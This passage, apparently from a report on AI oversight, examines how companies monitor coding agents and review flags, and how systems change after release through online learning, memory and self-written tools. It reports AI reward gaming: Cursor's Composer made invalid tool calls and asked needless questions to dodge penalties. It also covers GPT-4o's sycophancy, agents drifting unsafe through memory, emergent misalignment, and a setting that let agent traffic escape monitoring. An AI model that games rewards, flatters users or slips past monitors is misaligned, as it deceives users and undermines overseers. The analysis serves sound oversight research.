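The calculation covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and it combines figures from two reports. Anthropic extended this monitoring between the two reports, so the numbers of flags and readings may both have risen since the company counted 50 readings a week.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of OpenAI's internal coding runs went to people for review. They base this range on OpenAI's March 2026 post about monitoring its coding agents, which predates the layered system the company described in October. The two companies count different things at different stages, so the figures do not show which of them reviews more carefully.

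Review can be adequate even when people read only a small share of entries. In the million-entry log, reviewers read 0.028% of entries but see 81 of the 100 harmful ones. At Anthropic, adequate review depends on whether the second stage picks the right 50 flags. If 100 of a week's 100,000 flags were serious, even a perfect filter would leave half of the serious ones unread unless reviewers read more than 50 flags.

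Harmful calls missed before the flag matter as much as those missed after it. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents in August, and about 0.02% of miscellaneous traffic. If a monitor reads 25% of the harmful calls and flags 90% of those, a second stage keeps 90% of the flags, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they see, then people catch 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 16%, of the harmful calls. The 25% is Anthropic's figure, but the other rates are hypothetical because the company has not published a full set.

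Many decisions never enter a queue. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that software screens every action by agents on Anthropic's main platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Blocking is immediate, but it usually stops only one action, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing.

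Both companies test their after-the-event monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many survive the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Outsiders need five things to judge whether such a system works:

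- the share of the model's outputs that monitors read, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection
- synthetic attacks that resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures reveal little

Published figures would still depend on the company's own account of its systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Among other things, the evaluators would check whether staff escalate flags and review them properly. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing one setting caused the company's systems to misclassify agents' traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored.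 METR considered the flaw very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. A synthetic attack that enters through the normal route would not have revealed it.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

A random sample of the entries that a monitor did not flag gives a rough estimate of how much it misses. If a share q of those entries is harmful, the chance that n random ones contain no harm is

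(1 − q)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged entries and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the share of harmful ones is below about 0.1%. The first monitor left 989,911 entries unflagged, so this limit corresponds to about 990 missed harmful entries. The actual number in this example is 10, but reviewers cannot tell from the sample whether it is 10 or several hundred. To lower the limit to 100, they would have to read about 30,000 unflagged entries without finding a harmful one.

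The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If they recognise only 80% of harmful entries, the upper limit rises from 990 to about 1,240.

Reviewers learn more from a sample taken where misses are common. The second stage discarded 9,808 of the first monitor's flags, nine of them harmful. Reading 3,000 of those would turn up nearly three harmful entries on average, compared with 0.03 from 3,000 entries that the first monitor passed. It makes sense to sample heavily just below each threshold and lightly elsewhere. The light sample is still necessary because a kind of harm that the monitor cannot recognise may receive a very low score. OpenAI's 5% sample of traffic that its probes did not flag has the same purpose, although it goes to another automated monitor first.

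Reading unflagged entries also intrudes on people who have done nothing suspicious. In a post on its alignment blog, Anthropic says such reading may raise privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services.

Planted test cases avoid both problems. Staff insert entries they know to be harmful and count how many lead to the right decision. If they plant 100 entries, 81 reach reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 65, the whole process detects about 65%, plus or minus roughly nine percentage points. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this test for AI companies and cite American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples without having seen the known results.

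Apollo Research has planted failures in agents' transcripts to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested users answering permission prompts, not these reviewers. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated human review or the automated summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

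Planted cases have weaknesses too. Reviewers who suspect a test tend to behave differently, so their results on planted cases may be better than their normal performance. The cases also cover only harms that someone thought of. The organisation needs to keep a separate list of the planted cases, or a reviewer might freeze a real customer's account because of an invented entry.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to plant. If a bank upholds 20 complaints in a year and finds that its monitor had flagged 15 of those decisions, the estimated detection rate is 75%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Complaints also cover wrongful refusals much better than errors in the applicant's favour.

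Appeals serve the same purpose for false alarms. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but only 0.4% of all bans were overturned. The share of mistaken bans is probably between these two figures, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and those who do appeal are more likely than others to have a good case.

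### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many have turned out to be false. Boredom and a reasonable expectation that the next case will be harmless may both contribute, as with the testers who answered long runs of permission prompts. Whatever the cause, a reviewer's detection rate falls as the monitor's precision falls.

This can make a more sensitive monitor less useful. At the medium threshold, reviewers who recognise 80% of the 81 harmful flags catch 65. If the bank hired enough people to read all 887 flags at the low threshold, but the extra false alarms reduced their detection rate to 50%, they would catch 44 of the 87 harmful flags. The 50% is invented, but at any rate below about 74% they would catch fewer than at the medium threshold.

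Flags can also help reviewers stay attentive. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at a company that uses AI to make short video advertisements. Other AI models, called judges, flagged faults such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place. One reviewer checked the same 60 advertisements twice, two weeks apart. With the flags hidden, the reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the flags visible, the shares were 61%, 50% and 59%.

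This is one person's work on advertisements, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. It fits the evidence on alarm fatigue if what matters is how often a flag is worth reading. In a separate test, about half of the product judge's flags were correct, compared with fewer than 1% of the first monitor's flags in the million-entry log.

### Reviewers who accept too many flags

Reviewers can also accept flags that are wrong. In the main part of the same study, five reviewers checked 120 advertisements with the flags visible and accepted 75% of the product judge's findings. The judge's precision was only 0.46 when compared with blind labels, which people had made without seeing its output.

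The reviewers may have accepted fewer false alarms than the figures suggest, because their acceptance rate and the judge's precision in the blind test come from different scenes. The judge flagged 47% of the blind-labelled scenes and 70% of those in the main review, which suggests that the main review contained more faulty scenes. The published numbers imply that the judge flagged about 90% of faulty scenes and a third of sound ones in the blind test. If it performed the same way in the main review, about 65% of the scenes there were faulty and about 83% of its flags were right, so an acceptance rate of 75% would not be a sign of excessive trust. Agarwaal and colleagues note that precision rises with the share of faulty scenes, but say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

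The comparison with hidden flags is better evidence that flags influence people. On 60 of the advertisements, most reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the flags. Two reviewers who worked without flags marked 26% on average. Extra time does not explain the gap, since reviewers without flags marked only 35% even in the slower reviews. The flags may have drawn attention to real faults that are hard to spot, or they may have persuaded reviewers to mark scenes that had no fault. Probably both happened, but nobody can tell how much each contributed without blind labels for these scenes.

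The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags from the judge that checked pronunciation. They accepted 90% of the product judge's findings about garbled text, which anyone can verify at a glance, but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings.

A missing flag can also mislead reviewers. Agarwaal and colleagues counted 88 reviews in which a person marked a problem with the script. In 60 of them, the script judge had flagged nothing, so a system that left out the script question whenever there was no flag would have missed most of these problems. The company's software includes the question in every review.

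### Improving the reviewer's decision

Showing the evidence next to the flag is the easiest improvement. A reviewer who sees the letter's $3,040 beside the database's $3,400 can confirm or reject the flag in seconds, instead of searching the whole run to find out what "risk 26%" refers to. But the monitor selects the evidence and may omit the part that would clear the case, so the reviewer also needs a link to the full transcript. Summaries written by a model need the same link, especially while companies have done little to test them.

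Asking reviewers for an independent first judgement addresses over-acceptance more directly. The reviewer examines the entry and records her verdict before seeing the monitor's flag, and may then change her mind. Green's review found support for this order in other settings. But reviewers who never see the flag will probably miss some real faults. In the advertising study, a reviewer who was new to the material and worked without flags marked only 38% of the product faults that most reviewers had marked with flags visible, and some of the remaining 62% were presumably real.

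Doing both steps also takes longer. A review took a median of 2.9 minutes without flags and 4.1 minutes with them, so doing both could take about seven minutes. An organisation could reserve the double review for severe cases and a random sample of the rest. It could also mix flagged and unflagged entries in one queue without labelling them. With 281 flagged and 219 unflagged entries, about 16% of the queue would be harmful. Reviewers could no longer assume that every entry was suspicious, and the organisation could measure how often they report harm in harmless entries.

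Deadlines reduce delay, but they do not improve judgements and may make them hastier. They also need a default for when nobody answers in time. If pausing an agent would do little harm and its next action could be irreversible, the default should be to pause. For a loan refusal, an automatic approval might be as harmful as the refusal, so an overdue case should go to a second reviewer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI expects staff either to dismiss an alert quickly or to pause the agent within 30 minutes. The September run took two and a half hours to end, which suggests that a deadline also needs someone who can enforce it.

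The reviewer needs the authority to stop the system without first persuading the team that runs it. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and kept some of them closed until staff could review them by hand. After a pause like this, whoever wants to restart the work has to justify doing so. Because a mistaken flag can disrupt work needlessly, it is sensible to let the reviewer order a short pause alone but require a more senior decision to extend it.

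Of these measures, the authority to stop the system seems the most important for fast and irreversible harm, because even a well-informed reviewer can't prevent such harm in time if she can only write a report. For slower work such as lending, good evidence and occasional independent judgements are likely to prevent more mistakes. No study here compares all four measures on the same flags.

Some alerts require decisions that no reviewer can make, such as whether to abandon a costly training run. Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation process for serious findings by outside evaluators, which would also suit these alerts. A named senior employee would be formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If these bodies failed to act,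 the concerns would go to a government body.

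## How systems learn after release

When a reviewer corrects a wrong decision by a system that doesn't learn after release, she can usually expect the same mistake again until someone repairs the system. She can't be sure of this with a self-learning system, because its behaviour may already have changed. It can change through small adjustments to the weights after each case, scheduled retraining, reinforcement learning from users' reactions, stored memories, or tools and instructions that the system writes for itself. Some of these changes leave readable text, while others leave only altered numbers, which make it much harder to find out what happened.

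### Small weight changes after each case

In online learning, software adjusts the weights each time it learns how a case turned out. Suppose the bank's credit model adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability of default, p. When a loan ends, the software sets y to 1 if the borrower defaulted and to 0 if he repaid. It then changes each weight by

η × (y − p) × x,

where x is the value of that feature and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps.

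If a borrower with one late payment has an estimated 8% chance of default and the learning rate is 0.05, the weight on late payments falls by 0.004 when he repays and rises by 0.046 when he defaults. These changes cancel out as long as 8% of such borrowers default. If only 5% do, the weight drifts downwards, and after about 80 such loans the woman with two late payments would score just under 10% instead of 12%, even if no other weight had changed. The bank would now lend to her, although none of the 80 loans involved her and no single change was large enough to attract attention.

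Engineers can read the new weight, but they can't tell from it which loans changed it. To undo the change, they need a copy of the model saved beforehand, and restoring that copy also discards whatever the model has since learned from sound cases.

The large language models in general use don't learn this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives two reasons. A network spreads its knowledge across its weights, so new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could also teach a model bad behaviour if it updated after every conversation. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, models such as Claude don't learn from their conversations with users. Developers may collect feedback from those conversations, but they train, test and release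 a new version separately.

### Scheduled retraining

Scheduled retraining gathers many cases before it changes anything. At the bank it might work as follows:

1. Each June, software takes from the decision log every loan whose outcome the bank now knows.
2. Engineers train a new version of the model on those inputs and outcomes.
3. They compare the new version with the old one on loans that neither has seen.
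4. A manager approves the new version, and the bank installs it under a new number.

This is the easiest kind of learning to oversee because the training data can be inspected and the bank can reinstall the old version if the new one performs poorly. But the log has no repayment records for applicants the old version refused, so the new version may repeat the old version's wrongful refusals.

Developers can retrain a model without changing its original weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the model and adds small layers of trainable weights, called an adapter. Transformer reports that one adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and that Google lets customers adjust its Gemini models with adapters. Removing the adapter restores the original model. LoRA works for small updates but works poorly for large new skills.

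### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models, and it changes some of their weights several times a day in response to its users. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

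0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being trained. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and collect reactions to it before the next training step. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

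User reactions are a rough measure of quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stopped to answer the phone would unintentionally reject a good suggestion. Such accidents mostly average out over many users, but errors that consistently go in the same direction do not.

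Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours:

1. Programmers work with the current version, and software collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. The software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
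4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

At that pace, a week-old log entry could come from a version more than 30 releases back. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

The cycle also produced two behaviours that Cursor did not want. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the chance of success is 20%. A real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0, so training favours the invalid call. Cursor fixed the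 problem by treating invalid calls as failures.

Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Without intervention, it would have made far fewer edits of any kind. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with such tricks in real use than in simulated training, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't done. This is true of faults users can recognise, but a programmer who receives a sensible question has no reason to complain and cannot see that thousands of other people are getting more questions than they did last week.

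### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, user feedback helped cause a fault in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, since launching it in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company makes each update partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that rate answers for correctness, safety, popularity with users and other qualities.

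For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

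A hypothetical example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74. If a second change raises their share to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76, even though tests of either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

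OpenAI's tests of the finished update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Such feedback can mislead because someone who rates advice seconds after reading it can't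 yet know whether it was good.

OpenAI stored users' ratings of ChatGPT, then trained a new version of the model, tested it and decided to release it. The model did not learn during conversations. Because the change arrived on known dates and the old version still existed, OpenAI could go back to it. If the live model had adjusted its own weights after each rating, its flattery might have grown over several weeks, with no particular release to reverse.

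### Memories and written lessons

Stored notes can change a system's behaviour without any training. At the bank, the income-checking agent might learn a lesson like this:

1. A reviewer lowers an income that the agent entered, because the employer's letter gave pay before tax.
2. The agent saves a note: letters from this employer give pay before tax, so take off a fifth.
3. When another letter from that employer arrives, software finds the note and adds it to the text the model reads.
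4. The model enters the lower figure.

The note takes effect with the next letter, and anyone with access to the memory can read or delete it. It can also become outdated. If the employer starts quoting pay after tax, the bank's database will show $2,432 for an applicant who takes home $3,040.

Claude's memory of its users works the same way. According to Transformer, it is a separate database that the model consults, much like an attached file. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that even without a theoretical breakthrough, better notes and models that use them better will make this practical form of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Memory can also magnify other faults. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

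Some companies put the learning in a separate program. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a start-up whose software continuously learns how a customer's organisation works and rewrites employees' prompts before they reach a large model. The large model stays the same, so an organisation that logged only that model's version would have no record of changes in the learning software.

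### Tools and instructions that the system writes

An agent can turn a lesson into a program or a standing rule. After correcting several letters, the bank's agent might write a short program that deducts a fifth from every salary it reads, and save the program for future checks. Although the note was right for one employer, the program would give the wrong figure for every employer that quotes pay after tax.

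*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, treats the wider use of what an agent has learned as a central risk. It divides what an agent can change into weights, memory, tools and workflow, meaning the order of steps and the division of work between agents. The survey describes a process in which the agent acts and receives feedback, software proposes changes, and a selection rule keeps at most one. If a change helped once, that is some evidence that it is useful, but it doesn't justify applying the change everywhere. Harmless information can become harmful when it is applied too widely, even if there is no attacker and the log contains no false statements.

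Deleting the note would not delete the program derived from it or correct the incomes already in the database. Chen and colleagues found little research on how to repair programs and data derived from a deleted item, or on whether a removed influence returns once the agent resumes learning.

### The routes compared

| Route | Trigger | What the system stores | Speed | Who can inspect it | Whether it can be undone |
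|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight changes | Outcome of one case | Slightly different weights | Seconds after the outcome | Engineers, who see numbers without reasons | Only with a saved copy; later learning is lost too |
| Scheduled retraining | A date, or enough new cases | New version and its training data | Weeks to months | Engineers and auditors | Yes, by reinstalling the old version |
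| Users' reactions | Accepted or rejected work, ratings | Rewards and a new version | Hours at Cursor, months for GPT-4o | The developer | Yes, if the developer keeps old versions |
| Memories and lessons | A correction or a finished task | Text outside the weights | The next task | Anyone with access to the memory | Delete the note; its effects remain |
| Self-written tools and instructions | A repeated task or a successful method | Code or standing rules | The next use | Programmers who know the tool exists | Remove the tool and all copies; its effects remain |

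When a system learns after release, the changes that are easiest for people to read tend to go through the fewest checks before they take effect. Cursor tests new weights before releasing them to users, whereas an agent may save a note and act on it a minute later without a test or a person's approval.

### Frozen weights and a changing world

An agent with frozen weights and a growing memory is still a self-learning system. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also counts agents that modify only their memory or tools as self-evolving, if the change comes from experience, lasts, and alters how the agent acts. Its definition also requires the agent to initiate some of its own learning. Cursor's models might not qualify, because the company's engineers design and run the training.

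A system that learns nothing after release can still get worse through drift, as the credit model does when it keeps its old scores after the economy weakens. Likewise, a language model has no information about the result of an election held after its training. Rollback can undo harmful learning, but it doesn't fix drift because the earlier version is at least as outdated.

Further training can update a model after release. Inc. Russia, a business site, reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology in which one language model writes news articles and questions to train another. The researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035 so that no model could have seen the answers. With Synapse, Llama 3.1 answered about 74% of questions correctly, compared with 63% for one of the best alternatives. The updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind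 speed of an invented hurricane, and an ordinary database search worked better for those.

### What was in use in late 2026

By then, AI companies and lenders such as Upstart routinely retrained their systems between releases. Developers also confirm that ChatGPT has memory and that Cursor learns from users' reactions. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature from MVTec Software that adapts factory inspection systems to changing production. The evidence on tools that systems write for themselves comes more from research than from developers' reports. Gao and colleagues call fully autonomous self-improvement an aspiration.

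Large models that change their own weights during use were still confined to research. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In October, Chen and colleagues still described the weights of released language models as largely static, and a column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, suggested that safety concerns were probably holding the laboratories back. Forgetting is also an obstacle, and Google has published several attempts to overcome it. Its Titans design keeps the main model frozen and lets a small memory module adjust its own weights in response to surprising input. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another method for retaining knowledge during continual learning.

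### Models that produce their own training

SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows what learning through the weights could look like. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training material, called a self-edit:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several statements that follow from it.
2. Software fine-tunes the model on the passage and the statements, using LoRA.
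3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers compare five self-edits for each passage and train the model to write more like the one that helped most.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before this training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding statements it had written itself raised the figure to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing self-edits, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

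In a second test, a smaller model chose training settings for visual puzzles. After practice, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. The researchers had picked eight test puzzles that the model could solve with ideal settings, so the result is weak evidence about puzzles in general.

SEAL is far from ready for use in a product that learns all day. As the model learned passages one after another, its performance on earlier ones gradually declined. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, so a round with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the evaluations ran one at a time. The method also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself, but if it misread a passage, its questions might reward the misreading.

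SEAL's self-edits can change only training data and settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, keeps this restriction but notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the software around the model.

In the November 2026 preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. The model diagnosed its errors and edited the weights directly, without any training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

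That was the best of eight reported sessions, and in five of them the model withdrew its edit. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that every session started from the original weights, so the experiment did not show that gains can accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and by 26 November the newspaper had found no independent replication. Fan, Liu and their co-authors regard the method as a step towards models that keep upgrading themselves for life, but they want a person to approve every new model produced this way.

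## Why the changes are hard to predict

An engineer can know exactly how a system learns and still be unable to predict what it will do in six months. The rule that adjusts the bank's credit model is simple, but the weights it produces depend on borrowers who have not yet applied. Other causes also make the changes hard to predict, and most of them affect an agent's memory and tools as well as a model's weights.

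### Future inputs are unknown

If 8% of borrowers with one late payment default, as the bank's model estimates, online learning should leave the weight on late payments roughly unchanged. But a group of 100 such borrowers will not always include exactly eight defaults. There is about an 18% chance of five or fewer, which would lower the score of the woman with two late payments from 12% to below 10% and get her the loan. There is a similar chance of 11 or more, which would raise her score to about 15% or higher. Nobody can know in March how her score will change by June, even if borrowers in general do not change.

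An agent that writes its own tools has the same problem, because it writes each tool for the cases it has seen. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save a tool for it. The second was more sensitive, such as unpacking an archive that someone might have crafted to write files outside the chosen folder.

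Across eight language models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these failures, the saved tool was itself flawed. In the others, the tool was sound but the agent left out a safety check when using it. The researchers chose the pairs to expose known kinds of flaw, so 65.5% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary work. The result also does not show how often the same agents would have failed without a saved tool.

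### The order of experience matters

Suppose a system keeps an estimate that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new observation. If it receives 10 and then 20, the estimate goes to 5 and then to 12.5. If it receives 20 and then 10, the estimate goes to 10 and stays there. The same data give different results because recent observations count for more. Scheduled retraining avoids most of this effect by using all the cases together. A plain average of 10 and 20, for example, is 15 in either order.

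Order matters more when early lessons change what the system does next. If the income-checking agent's first correction concerns an employer that quotes pay before tax, the agent may write a program that deducts a fifth from every salary. If the first correction concerns an employer that quotes pay after tax, it may save a note to check whether each letter gives pay before or after tax. The agent would then make different mistakes in each case, and so receive different corrections. Ten corrections can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, so the bank cannot test every order.

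A single event can also outweigh dozens of earlier ones. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its experiences, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The test at round 50 gave no warning of this. One simulation with ten test requests cannot show how often this happens in real customer service, but it shows that a steady record is weak evidence of how a system with a growing memory will behave later.

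### New learning can overwrite old

Suppose one weight, w, affects two tasks. The error on the old task is (w − 2)² and the error on the new task is (w − 5)². Training on the old task moves w to 2, where the error on that task is 0. Training on the new task then moves w to 5, and the error on the old task rises to 9. Training on both together would move w to 3.5, with an error of 2.25 on each. A large network has many more weights and can often do both tasks well, but training on the new task alone does nothing to preserve performance on the old one.

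A model that keeps learning may lose safety behaviours. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They trained two models with 7 billion weights for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests declined gradually, and safety could fall even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Another agent, which had taught itself to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites. A commercial developer could mix safety examples into every round of training, so its models might not decline in the same way.

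Written lessons can also interfere with each other. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in a simulated market and revise their stored notes or skills after each session, while the model's weights stayed fixed. To measure forgetting, they tested each agent after two sessions in one type of market, then repeated the test after three more sessions in other types. The table compares an agent that never updated its memory with agents that revised their written skills using SkillOpt or SkillBoost.

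| | No updates | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gain compared with no updates | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Paths on which the score fell | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Average fall on those paths | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Average loss on the worst 10% of paths | 7.5 | 12.7 | 5.8 |

SkillOpt improved overall performance. Its agents got worse on slightly fewer paths (sequences of learning sessions) than agents that never learned, but when they did get worse, the drops were far larger. A developer who looked only at the average would have approved SkillOpt without noticing these larger drops.

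The agent without updates also did worse on the repeated test on almost a quarter of paths, because a language model's decisions vary from run to run. A worse result on one path is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and the comparison across many paths is much stronger evidence. A better average did not always come with worse failures, since SkillBoost improved both. But SkillBoost comes from the same researchers, so an independent test would be useful.

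Skills that worked with one model did not always help another. Lin and colleagues copied skills learned by a large model to three smaller ones. SkillBoost's skills raised the score of a model with 27 billion weights by 1.96, but raised the score of a model with 9 billion weights by only 0.03. A company that replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's memory cannot assume that the old skills will have the same effect. The experiment covers five learning sessions in a simulated market, so it does not show how much a commercial assistant forgets over months of use.

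### Narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere

Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on something narrow. In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, these models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

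Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the training data presented as educational. Neither caused the wider change, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. The apparent reason for writing the code also seems to matter. OpenAI found a similar spread from a narrow subject to unrelated ones when it trained a model on bad advice about car maintenance.

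Later work has found other routes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey by Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), describes research in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards went on to misbehave more widely as agents. It also cites research in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that did not explicitly mention the trait. But Gong and colleagues caution that such experiments do not by themselves establish that models drift over a series of updates.

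These experiments are also weak evidence about how often an ordinary product update goes wrong. Betley and colleagues deliberately assembled a harmful training set, whereas a company would normally try to remove flawed examples and mix in other data. The experiments still matter for testing, because a developer who fine-tunes a model to write code and tests only its code could miss a change in how it answers medical questions.

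### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Stored experience can have similar side effects. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only. The agents worked on realistic copies of websites or planned household chores in a simulated home. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests with and without the memories, keeping the weights fixed throughout.

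| Model | Web requests, before | Web requests, after | Household requests, before | Household requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The web test in the table had only 100 requests, so Claude's increase of six could be due to chance. But the study covered seven models and three sets of harmful requests, and the rate rose in all 21 comparisons.

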